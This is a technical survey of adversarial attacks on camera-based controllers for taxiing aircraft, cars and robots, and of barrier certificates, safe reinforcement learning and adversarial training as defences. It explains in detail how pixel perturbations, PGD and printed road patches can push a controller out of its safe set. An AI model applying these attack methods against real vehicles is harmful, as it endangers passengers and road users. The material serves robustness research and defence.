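# Adversarial robustness of vision-based controllers and what neural barrier certificates add to it

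## Vision-based controllers, perturbations and safe sets

A vision-based controller uses camera images to steer a machine, such as a car, a drone or a taxiing aircraft. Modern ones contain a neural network, whose output can change greatly when the input changes in a way a person would hardly notice. Because the controller's output turns a wheel or a rudder, such a change may send the machine somewhere it must not be.

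Control engineers can prove that a machine never reaches an unsafe state by using a barrier certificate, a function of the machine's physical state that must satisfy certain inequalities. In a neural barrier certificate, that function is a trained neural network. Whether such a proof helps against a doctored camera image depends on the control loop that connects the camera to the machine.

### From state to image and back

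Runway taxiing is a common test problem in this field, partly because it is small enough to write down in full. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulates an aircraft that rolls along a runway at 5 metres per second and should keep to the centreline. The aircraft's state x consists of its distance from the centreline (the cross-track error), the angle between its nose and the runway (the heading error) and its position along the runway. The simulation repeats the following steps ten times per simulated second.

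1. The camera turns the state into an image, y = p(x). Here the image has only 8 by 16 pixels.
2. An estimator q, a neural network, turns the image into a state estimate, x̂ = q(y).
3. A controller k turns the estimate into an action, u = k(x̂). Here the action is a rudder angle, proportional to the estimated errors.
4. The dynamics f, the laws of motion of the aircraft, turn the old state and the action into a new state, from which the camera takes the next image.

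Written as one line, the closed loop is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, k(q(p(x_t)))).

Suppose the estimator places the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead. With the gains that Rober and colleagues use, the controller sets the rudder to 3.7 degrees, which turns the aircraft by about 0.4 degrees before the next image arrives. A single wrong estimate therefore has almost no effect, but a run of errors in the same direction adds up, because each action changes the state from which the next image comes. The state-estimate error is x̂ − x, and many safety arguments need a bound δ on its size: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ δ.

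The part of the loop that is difficult to analyze is p. The dynamics have equations, and the neural network is itself a very long formula. But *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a formula that takes a car's position and gives the picture its camera will record. Proving anything about the loop therefore requires a model of the camera or an assumption about the estimate.

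### End-to-end and modular designs

In the modular taxiing loop, an estimator produces x̂ and a separate controller acts on it. An end-to-end design replaces both with a single network π that maps the image y directly to an action, u = π(y). *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces this idea to ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989. ALVINN had a camera input of 30 by 32 units, a laser range finder, 29 hidden units and an output layer that encoded how sharply to turn.

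Modular driving software usually has prediction and planning stages between perception and control. Mistakes in early stages affect later ones, so a misread traffic light can lead to a bad plan and possibly a collision. But an engineer can find the stage where the mistake began, which is much harder in an end-to-end network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, however, finds the term "end-to-end" overloaded, since many systems described that way keep an internal structure and only train the parts together to optimize the final driving plan.

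For proofs, a narrower and more useful test is whether the system ever computes an estimate x̂ that can be compared with the true x. If it does, perception error can be measured, and control theory can help a good deal. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, observe that with a perfect estimator, or one with known error bounds, the rest of lane keeping is a classical control problem. Learned estimators, however, do not come with known error bounds.

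In either design, safety is a property of the system's state. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that nobody can meaningfully specify a safety property over raw images. Whether a car is inside its lane depends on its position, but the same position produces different images at noon and in rain at dusk. An image may also have tens of thousands of pixels, while the position has only a handful of coordinates. If an attacker feeds a car that is drifting over the line an image of the middle of the lane, a definition of safety over images would classify that car as safe. Wu and colleagues therefore define safety over the true state. They assume that the developer knows this state during training, for instance from a simulator, even though the deployed machine has only images.

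### What an attacker may change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input that an attacker chooses to make the output wrong in a way that serves the attacker. It differs from ordinary sensor noise because it is chosen deliberately.

In the most studied version the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. The estimator receives y + Δ in place of y, with

‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm on the left is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, so the bound ε limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change. In their taxiing attack, Rober and colleagues set ε = 0.021. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, that is 0.021 × 255 ≈ 5.4 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel at level 120 may move to any level from 115 to 125. Some papers use other units. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives ε directly in grey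 levels, and its ε of 5 is about the same as an ε of 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Researchers know that the bound is a convenience. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses it but concedes that such distances measure visual similarity badly. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel barely alters its appearance but can change pixels along sharp edges by a hundred levels or more.

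A patch attack changes only one region of the image or scene, but it can change that region in any way, including turning black pixels white. A printed sticker is one example. Patches can be very effective. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested robot policies on manipulation tasks, and seven attacks each cut the success rate to 10 percent or less without a defence.

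An attacker can also change the scene in front of the camera instead of the image data. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) reports that marks resembling skid marks or construction markings on a simulated road caused lane violations and crashes. Light, fog, rain and a knocked camera mount also belong here because each alters the function p itself. No attacker chooses the fog, but a proof that must hold for every fog density within some range has to cover the worst density, just as it would if an attacker had chosen it.

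A guarantee against one kind of perturbation does not extend to another. For example, a proof that covers all changes of up to 5 grey levels per pixel does not cover even a small sticker that changes a few dozen pixels by 200 levels.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Rober and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the estimator's structure and parameters and can compute the Δ that pushes its output towards a false state of the attacker's choosing. A black-box attacker lacks this access. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has only recordings of the controller's normal behaviour, trains a substitute controller on them, and computes the perturbations on the substitute. The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal when testing a controller, because one that withstands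 a poorly informed attacker may still fall to a better informed one. It matters very little for a proof that covers every Δ within the bound, because that includes any Δ within the bound that a fully informed attacker could choose.

Perturbations also differ in how they change over time. Wu and colleagues let the attacker choose a new perturbation for every frame, a sequence Δ_0, Δ_1, and so on, each within ε. This requires a person or malware that can alter images between the camera and the network. A universal perturbation is a single Δ that works on every image; *UniAda* (2026) computes one that disturbs steering and acceleration at once. A sticker on the road falls between these two cases, since it is fixed but grows and moves in the image as the car approaches. The per-frame attacker is the strongest because it can also repeat one Δ, so a proof against all sequences also covers the universal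 perturbation of the same size.

### Safe sets and forward invariance

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definitions. The safe set, in which the system must remain, is

{ x : h(x) ≥ 0 },

where h is a function of the state, positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. A closed loop is safe with respect to the set when the set is forward invariant.

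Lane keeping shows why the second definition is stricter than it seems. Let d be the car's distance from the centre of the lane and L the width of the lane. Miao and colleagues count the car as unsafe once |d| ≥ L/2, so the natural first try is h(x) = L/2 − |d|. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car at d = 1.7 metres has h = 0.1 and is inside the set. If it is travelling at 25 metres per second and pointed 5 degrees outwards, it drifts sideways at about 2.2 metres per second and crosses the limit in a twentieth of a second. Stopping that drift within the remaining 10 centimetres would take a sideways acceleration of more than twice gravity, which road tyres cannot supply, so the car will cross the limit even though h is still positive.

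So no controller can make this set forward invariant. A usable safe set has to leave out the lost states, which means that h must depend on heading and speed as well as on d. One can still work out such an h by hand for a car, but this is difficult for machines with more complicated dynamics, which is the main reason for training a neural network to represent h.

Invariance is a property of the whole control loop, so a set that is invariant under one controller may not be under another. Papers also differ in the time span they consider. Ames and colleagues require invariance for as long as the motion continues, Wu and colleagues check a fixed number of steps, and Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, check a taxiing aircraft over 20 seconds.

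### Prediction, reward and safety

Studies of attacks report results in measures that cannot be converted into one another, and readers can easily mistake a result about one measure for a result about another.

Prediction error is the easiest to measure. The UniAda attack causes 6.6 degrees more steering error than its closest competitor on one driving system. Whether a difference that large puts a car off the road depends on the speed, the width of the lane and what the controller does with the images that follow. Lin and colleagues isolated the controller's effect by fixing an error bound wide enough to contain 99.7 percent of their taxiing estimator's errors on test images and varying only the controller's two gains. The worst errors within the bound could push the aircraft off the runway with the original gains, but not with some others.

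Reward is the running score that a controller trained by reinforcement learning tries to maximise. It usually increases with speed and progress, so a controller can score highly and still be unsafe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained simulated robots on two tasks: running fast between two boundaries, and circling inside a permitted region. A separate cost counted violations of these limits. They then perturbed the robots' observations to make the reward as high as possible. The observations were state readings, not images, so ε here is not measured in grey levels.

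| Task | ε | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.05 | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, run | 0.025 | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Ant, run | 0.025 | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circle | 0.05 | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circle | 0.025 | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant, circle | 0.025 | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

The attack raised the cost in all six cases and the reward in four. The safety limits had been keeping the robots from higher rewards, and the attack pushed them past those limits. An operator who watched only the running car's reward would have concluded that it was performing well. An older attack, designed to lower the reward, often did little to raise the cost, apparently because robots that perform badly tend to stay away from the dangerous regions.

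Some benchmarks combine route completion and infractions into a single score. The driving score in *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks in the driving simulator CARLA, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. A car that finishes the route with a penalty factor of 0.5 gets the same score as one that stops halfway and breaks no rules.

A system is safe in the strict sense if its state never enters the unsafe set. This definition doesn't require the system to do anything useful, so a parked car meets it in most settings. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, make safety a hard constraint and performance a soft one, which is relaxed when the two conflict. Wu and colleagues formulate the adversarial version as a search for the largest ε at which no sequence of perturbations can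 bring the system into an unsafe state. By that standard, a car that stops in an empty lane because of a doctored image is still safe, although it has failed at its task.

A barrier function addresses only this last goal. It can prove that under a controller k the state never leaves the set h(x) ≥ 0. But the usual proof assumes that the machine carries out k(x), the action computed from the true state. Under attack, the machine carries out k(q(y + Δ)) instead, so the proof may not hold when the image is perturbed. Rober and colleagues note that most work on safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, also assumes perfect knowledge of the state.

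## How a changed image drives a controller out of its safe set

An attacker who changes pixels by only a few grey levels needs many of these changes to add up to a large error in the network's output. To push the machine out of its safe set, the errors from many successive images must then add up to a large change in its state.

### From pixels to a wrong estimate

Take the estimated offset of the taxiing aircraft, and suppose that for images close to the current image y it is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels:

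q(y + Δ) ≈ q(y) + g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + gₙΔₙ.

The weight gᵢ is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the brightness of pixel i, in metres per unit of brightness. To raise the estimate as far as possible, an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes raises the estimate, and the total increase is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

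Suppose each of the 128 pixels has a weight of 2 metres in one direction or the other. With ε = 0.021, changing one pixel moves the estimate by up to 4 centimetres, and changing all 128 so that their effects add up moves it by up to 5.4 metres. Random changes within the same bound mostly cancel and typically move it by about 27 centimetres. The ratio of the largest shift to the typical random shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels, from about 20 here to about 465 for a greyscale image of 200 by 360 pixels. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, shrank their runway images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16, partly because a smaller input might make the network harder to fool.

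The simplest attack, the gradient-sign step, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full amount:

Δ = ε · sign(∇_y J(y)).

Here J is the attacker's objective, the number the attacker wants to raise, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component. But a real network is not linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

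Δ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ = clip(Δ⁽ʲ⁾ + α · sign(∇_y J(y + Δ⁽ʲ⁾)), −ε, ε).

The clip function cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* uses 25 steps of 0.05ε, so a component can reach its limit in 20 steps and has five left to reverse direction. PGD usually finds a strong perturbation but isn't guaranteed to find the strongest, so a controller that withstands it may still fail against a perturbation found by a better search.

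### From a wrong label to an unsafe state

In an attack on an image classifier, J measures how badly the output fits the correct label, and the attack succeeds once the predicted label changes. A controller doesn't output a label, so the attacker has to decide which wrong output will do harm, and this depends on where the machine is.

If the controller contains an estimator, the attacker can choose a false state x* and push the estimate towards it:

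J(Δ) = −‖q(y + Δ) − x*‖.

Rober and colleagues use this objective. The controller steers to correct the error it perceives, so the false state is usually not where the attacker wants the machine to go. In one of their experiments, a simulated vehicle follows a roughly circular path inside a square region and locates itself by its distances to four landmarks. The attack pushes the estimated position towards the centre of the circle. The controller then steers outwards to return to its path, which moves the true position towards the edge of the region.

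Against an end-to-end controller π, an attacker can push the action itself, for instance the rudder angle, as far left as possible. But a hard left turn is harmless in the middle of an empty car park. To aim at a future unsafe state, the attacker needs some way to predict the consequences of an action. Liu and colleagues use a learned function Q_c(x, u), which estimates the total safety cost the machine will incur if it takes action u in state x and then continues as usual. Their maximum-cost attack maximises

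J(Δ) = Q_c(x, π(y + Δ)).

The true state x stays fixed in this formula because the attack changes only what the controller perceives. Here "as usual" means that Q_c predicts what follows from one altered observation if all later ones are clean, so the attacker does not plan a sequence of changes.

The demonstration-guided attack replaces Q_c with two models that an outsider can learn from recordings. One predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, and the other scores how unsafe that next observation looks. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three factors: how the current observation affects the action, how the action affects the next observation, and how the next observation affects the score. If any factor is close to zero, the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction for changing the image.

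Some attackers plan ahead. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an adversary trained by reinforcement learning picks a target action for the car at each step to maximise its own total reward over the whole drive. A gradient method then computes the perturbation that should produce that action. This separates choosing which mistakes will cause a crash from working out how to cause each one.

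### The taxiing aircraft worked through

The taxiing benchmark is simple enough to calculate what a wrong estimate does. Let d be the offset from the centreline in metres, positive to the left, and θ the heading error in degrees. Suppose the attacker adds a constant bias b to the estimated offset and leaves the estimated heading correct. For small angles, the simulation of Rober and colleagues, without its random disturbances, becomes

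φ_t = −0.74 (d_t + b) − 0.44 θ_t

θ_{t+1} ≈ θ_t + 0.1 φ_t

d_{t+1} ≈ d_t + 0.0087 θ_t,

where φ is the rudder angle in degrees. The aircraft settles when nothing changes any more, which requires θ = 0 and φ = 0, and therefore d = −b. If the estimator always places the aircraft 5 metres too far left, the aircraft comes to roll 5 metres to the right of the centreline, where the estimator reports a perfect position.

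The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline, so a constant bias of more than 10 metres takes the aircraft off it. With b = 12, an aircraft that starts on the centreline crosses the right edge after about 11 seconds, or 110 images. At that moment, its estimated position is still 2 metres left of the centreline.

A constant heading bias of c degrees moves the resting line by a further 0.44c/0.74 metres, or about 0.6 metres per degree. A heading bias alone would have to reach nearly 17 degrees to put the aircraft off the runway, but a false offset of 6 metres combined with a false heading of 7 degrees in the same direction is enough.

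If the same 12-metre error changes sign at random from one image to the next, the rudder swings by almost 9 degrees each way, but the aircraft typically strays only about 1 metre from the centreline. Most of the swings cancel before they have turned the aircraft far. The noisy estimator and the attacked one are both wrong by 12 metres in every image, but only the attacked one is dangerous, so a test with random sensor noise is little help in predicting what an attacker could do.

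The rudder cannot turn beyond 12 degrees, and a single image that produces full rudder moves an otherwise undisturbed aircraft by at most 17 centimetres before the controller corrects the course. But if the attacker holds full rudder for about 3 seconds, or roughly 30 images, the aircraft ends up about 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 38 degrees outwards. It is still 5 metres inside the runway's edge, but even immediate full rudder in the other direction cannot keep it on the runway.

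An attacker might instead hold the estimate constant, say at 2 metres left of the centreline with the nose straight ahead. The controller then gets no feedback about the aircraft's true position or heading, so the rudder stays at about 1.5 degrees and the aircraft keeps turning until it leaves the runway after about 12 seconds. This attack doesn't require smaller pixel changes, because by the time the aircraft reaches the edge, the estimate has to be wrong by 12 metres in position and about 18 degrees in heading.

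These calculations assume that the attacker can produce the required error at every position along the path. Whether a given ε allows that depends on the estimator. In a simulation by Rober and colleagues, a PGD attack with ε = 0.021 drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway, while an aircraft with their safety filter stayed on it.

### Searching for a sequence that fails

Julian and colleagues had already looked for such sequences in 2020, using an earlier version of the taxiing problem. They simulated a Cessna in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing that delivered one image per second. The controller used a different steering law from the one above. Without an attack, the aircraft was never much more than 1 metre off the centreline after 20 seconds in 400 runs with different clouds, starting positions and times of day.

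Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator as a black box and searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Failure here means that the aircraft is more than 10 metres off the centreline before it has travelled 200 metres. Searching over all possible changes to 128 pixels at every step would be impractical, so for each image a verification tool called Marabou computes the perturbation within the pixel bound that turns the rudder command furthest to one side or the other. The search then only has to choose the direction and strength of the push for each image. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations on the branches that have looked promising so far.

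When the search could only push left or right at full strength, it found no failure with a pixel bound of 0.027. With 0.028, about 7 grey levels, it found one that took 26 steps, and with 0.040 one that took 11. The failed search at 0.027 doesn't prove that no failure exists at that bound, so the threshold may be less sharp than it looks. The threshold also depends on the control loop. With a bound of 0.02, the aircraft in this study never strayed more than 5 metres, but an almost equal bound was enough to cause a failure for Rober and colleagues, who used another steering law and ten images per second.

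At 0.040, the attack could push the aircraft left the whole time. At 0.035 this was no longer enough, but the search found an attack that first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, across the centreline and off the taxiway. With six strengths to choose from, the attack made the aircraft swing from side to side until it had enough momentum to leave the taxiway.

In the worked example above, by contrast, the loop damps oscillations so strongly that even a perfectly timed change in the bias's sign moves the aircraft less than 1 percent further than a constant bias of the same size. The longer interval between images in the older loop may have weakened its damping. The achievable error also depended on position. Julian and colleagues found that the network was much easier to fool while the aircraft crossed the gap between two dashes of the centreline, and when they replayed the attack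 from other starting points, it succeeded only on paths that crossed in a gap. So an attacker may need to steer the aircraft to a gap before pushing it out of the safe set.

Random perturbations were a weak attack. For each image, Julian and colleagues drew 5,000 at the 0.035 bound and kept the one that changed the output most, but the aircraft still never strayed more than 5 metres.

The study also explains why checking single images is not enough. A verifier can show that no perturbation within the bound changes the rudder command by more than some amount, but determining how large a change the aircraft tolerates also requires analyzing its dynamics. Later researchers verified the whole taxiing loop before deployment.

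### Attacks on controllers trained to be safe

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected safety cost below a limit. Liu and colleagues argue that this training tends to leave the policy vulnerable to attacks on its observations, although one might expect it to withstand them better than an ordinary policy.

Liu and colleagues call a task tempting if some policy can earn more reward by breaking the cost limit than the best policy that respects it. For a car rewarded for speed, the tempting policies are the ones that drive too fast. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the best safe policy in a tempting task reaches the cost limit exactly, so a small change to the image can be enough to make it exceed the limit.

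An attack that lowers the reward often moves the policy away from that edge. The older attack that Liu and colleagues tested selects the observation that changes the policy's action the most, regardless of what the new action does. For the circling car, this attack raised the cost less than random noise did.

Liu and colleagues compared three better attacks on policies that had almost no safety violations when not attacked. The first changes the action as much as possible, but only when the predicted future cost is already high. The second maximises the predicted cost, and the third maximises the predicted reward. The table gives the average safety cost per episode.

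| Task | Well-timed action change | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, run | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, run | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, circle | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, circle | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant, circle | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Good timing alone achieved little except on the circling drone, where it produced the highest cost of the three. Maximising the reward was the most damaging attack in three tasks and practically tied for first in two more. Surprisingly, it beat an attack designed to maximise the cost, possibly because a policy that rarely breaks the rules gives the cost predictor few violations to learn from. In the demonstration-guided study, an attack that followed the gradient of the cost predictor also did poorly on a small robot car. It drove the car off its track in only 3 of 10 runs, because the prediction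 was nearly flat within the allowed perturbations and following its gradient mostly reduced the throttle.

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage from perturbing a single observation. If L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C is the largest possible cost of one step and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in the next step, then

added expected cost ≤ 2LεC (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

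The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs a little less weight. With γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99, while p is at most 1, so nearly all of the damage the bound allows comes from what happens after the next step. A smoother policy, with a small L, limits the damage, but the bound applies to an average cost and does not rule out the machine entering an unsafe state.

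The newer demonstration-guided study found the same pattern with an attacker who cannot see inside the policy. In the running-drone task, stronger perturbations raised the average cost from 9 to 256 and the reward from 829 to 964. In a driving simulator, the reward barely changed while speeding violations rose from almost none to about 12 per episode. Random noise at ε = 0.10 also raised the circling car's cost from 0.7 to 39, compared with about 101 for an attack guided by the learned safety score. Noise averages out for an aircraft with 10 metres of room on either side, but when a policy works close to its limit, even brief excursions count as violations.

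The cost per episode can also fall when an attack does more damage. As the attack on the circling drone grew stronger, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 percent. Violations per step almost tripled, but the cost per episode fell because the episodes had fewer steps.

Most of these policies read positions and speeds, but the robot car's policy used a camera image that a separate network had compressed to 128 numbers. The demonstration-guided attack drove the car off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations of the same size did so in none of 5 runs. The attacker perturbed the 128 numbers, not the pixels, so the result applies to a compromised perception system and does not establish whether changing the image could produce the same numbers.

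### What adversarial training recovers

In adversarial training, the policy learns from perturbed observations. Liu and colleagues compute these observations during training, update the policy on the resulting experience, and increase ε slowly so that the attack does not prevent learning altogether.

Training against the maximum-reward attack reduced the average cost under either of the two main attacks to below 7 in all six tasks. For the running car, it fell from 184 to less than 0.1, whereas training on random noise left it at 184. Training against the attack also reduced reward in normal operation, by 11 percent for the running car and by 49 percent for the circling drone.

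In theory, a policy that meets the cost limit under the worst possible attacker meets it under every attacker with the same bound. But the policy trains only against the attacks that the gradient method finds, which may not be the worst. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker whose perturbations build on one another over time. Each step can change the perturbation only up to a limit, which grows as the attack goes on. Against this attacker, the cost of policies trained against the maximum-cost attack rose from 9 to 25 for a circling ball and from 5 to 29 for a running ball, but stayed about the same for the two cars.

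A limit on how fast the perturbation may change cannot make an ideal attacker stronger, because it only removes options. The higher costs therefore suggest that the maximum-cost attack did not find better perturbation sequences available within the same pixel-style bound. Xu and colleagues also built a defence against their own attacker, which had the lowest cost in all four tasks under that attack. Against the older maximum-cost attack, their defence did worse in all four tasks than the policies trained specifically for it.

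The demonstration-guided study also retested policies that Liu and colleagues had released. At ε = 0.10, adversarial training reduced the circling car's cost only from 97 to between 65 and 72. It made the running drone worse, with costs of 108 to 259 compared with 66 without it. Liu and colleagues had published results for smaller bounds, 0.05 and 0.025, so the larger perturbation may partly explain these results.

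Another kind of training, which penalises the policy for acting differently on clean and perturbed observations, did better in the retest. One variant cut the circling car's cost to 0.8 and the running drone's to zero, but it earned about half the undefended policy's reward on the running-drone task. Liu and colleagues had found this approach unreliable, and the two studies used different attacks and bounds, so neither ranking of the defences looks settled.

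Wu and colleagues applied their stricter standard, the largest ε at which they could prove safety, to policies that drive from images in a simple highway simulator. They counted collisions and near misses within 5, 10 or 15 steps as unsafe. Ordinary adversarial training gave no meaningful guarantee and often reduced the reward as well. A policy without a guarantee may still be safe from attack, since the proof method may be too weak to show it. A hybrid method gave consistently better guarantees with little loss of reward. It trained the estimator and the policy on computed bounds for their worst outputs instead of on individual attacks.

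## Attacks tested on driving systems and robots

In the taxiing example, a wrong estimate was dangerous only if it lasted and kept pushing the aircraft in the same direction. Researchers have tried to produce such errors in cars and robot arms, mostly in simulators. Their results are hard to compare because the attackers had different knowledge and "success" meant anything from a slightly lower score to a crash.

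### Painted lines and road patches

*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) used an optimiser to choose where to paint black lines resembling skid marks on a road in the CARLA simulator. The attack mainly targeted an end-to-end network trained to imitate human drivers. The attacker didn't need the network's parameters, only many simulated drives to test different lines.

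On a right-hand bend, the car collided in 95 percent of the 600 drives in the most successful search. On a straight road, it collided in only 7.5 percent but entered the opposite lane in 77 percent. On a left-hand bend, it nearly always entered the opposite lane but never collided. Because the optimiser chose these drives while searching for harmful lines, the percentages measure how easily it found them, not how often an ordinary skid mark would cause a crash.

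The results depended heavily on what the optimiser maximised. When it maximised the sum of the steering angles, only 1 percent of straight-road drives entered the opposite lane. The network tended to steer back after a swerve, so left and right steering cancelled in the sum, and a car that had left its lane could score the same as one that had not. Maximising the sum of the absolute differences from a normal drive avoided this problem and gave the 77 percent.

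The same study tested attacks meant to make the car take a wrong turn at an intersection without a collision or lane violation. These attacks succeeded in 0 to 26 percent of attempts, depending on the turn. Such an attack could still matter a great deal to a passenger.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source system that keeps a real car centred in its lane, using a printed road patch that resembled a dirty repair. The patch used only shades of grey, stayed darker than the lane lines and left those lines visible, so a human driver would still see the correct lane. The attacker knew the system's software in full and had camera footage of the road.

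The attack counted as successful if it moved the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. In a highway lane 3.6 metres wide, 0.735 metres is enough for a centred car to touch the lane line, and 2.5 seconds is a common estimate of drivers' average reaction time. Across 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5 percent of the time and took at most 0.903 seconds on average.

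OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering angle can change. Sato and colleagues calculate that one deceptive image can therefore shift a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next image arrives. At 20 images per second, an average attack of 0.9 seconds needs about 18 deceptive images in a row. The attack therefore has to account for the car's movement, because each shift changes the angle from which the camera sees the patch.

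Touching the lane line is a stricter criterion than Miao and colleagues' lane-keeping limit, which is measured from the centre of the car. At a deviation of 0.735 metres, h(x) = L/2 − |d| is still about 1.07 metres, but the attack has already turned the car outwards. In a driving simulator, the attacked car then hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

### From detection errors to driving errors

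Lane detectors are usually compared on single images. The standard accuracy score is the share of lane points that a detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether this score predicts how well a car drives under attack. They connected four detectors to OpenPilot's steering software and simulated 20 recorded highway drives, attacking each drive once to steer the car left and once to steer it right.

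The table shows the results of attacks that drew an extra line on the road. The attacker could observe each detector's output but did not know its parameters. A drive without an attack counted as failed if the car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path. An attack succeeded if it moved the car that far, in the intended direction, from the path the car took with the same detector and no attack.

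| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, drawn line | Failed drives, no attack | Successful attacks, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 20% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 30% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 25% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 5% | 30% |

LaneATT had the best accuracy under this attack but was the easiest to push out of position. PolyLaneNet had the worst accuracy without an attack but drove best both with and without one. UltraFast did badly on both accuracy and driving, so Sato and Chen overstate the result when they describe the two rankings as opposite.

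The accuracy score leaves out much of what matters for steering. If both detected lane lines are shifted but still parallel to the real ones, many points can be more than 20 pixels off while the car stays in its lane. PolyLaneNet's detected lines usually stayed parallel to the lane when the model was attacked. The score also weights all errors equally, although errors close to the car affect steering more than errors far ahead.

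PolyLaneNet may still be less robust than the table suggests. It tends to predict straight lines, which suits highways. When Sato and Chen reused the lines they had optimised against LaneATT, these moved the PolyLaneNet car out of position, to either side, in 90 percent of cases. Lines optimised against PolyLaneNet itself did so in only 48 percent, because the search had failed to find the better attacks.

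Large perception errors can be harmless. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues on attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70 percent of the time. These attacks could still fail to affect a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

Tracking is a likely reason, because a tracker keeps following an object for a while after the detector loses it. If a detector missed an object in 70 percent of images and the misses were independent, it would miss the object in ten consecutive images only about 3 percent of the time. An attacker can try to make the misses consecutive, so the actual figure could be higher. Still, the example shows why a misdetection rate alone is a poor predictor of crashes.

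Nguyen and colleagues ran their own tests on small self-driving vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network used camera images of the road ahead to predict a point to steer towards. They ran ten trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. In all but one of the attacks, the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. The exception used a projector to shine false lane lines onto the track.

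The projected lines changed the steering command by 0.27 on average, and a PGD attack on the pixels changed it by 0.42. For comparison, the command's magnitude was about 0.29 during a logged stretch of normal driving. Replacing the network's output directly produced the largest change, 0.72.

The PGD result is hard to interpret. The attack could change each pixel by up to 1 in the network's normalised units, or about 57 grey levels, far more than in the taxiing attacks. But it began from a random perturbation and took only ten steps of 0.01, so the optimisation could move each pixel by at most about 6 grey levels, and much of the perturbation may have been random noise. Computing the attack on the vehicle's own processor also cut the frame rate by 68.5 percent. This probably doesn't explain the steering error by itself, since attacks that only removed or delayed images cut the frame rate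 by about 75 percent and changed the steering by less than 0.1.

These trials show that an attack can disturb a physical vehicle's steering in real time. But the main measure was the change in the steering command, which cannot be converted into a rate of crashes or lane departures.

### Generative driving planners

Many recent driving systems are generative planners. Such a planner uses features from the camera images to score each path in a fixed set, then follows the path with the highest score, rather than computing a single steering angle. An attacker can make it choose a dangerous path by raising that path's score above the safe path's, without gradually bending the safe path into a dangerous one.

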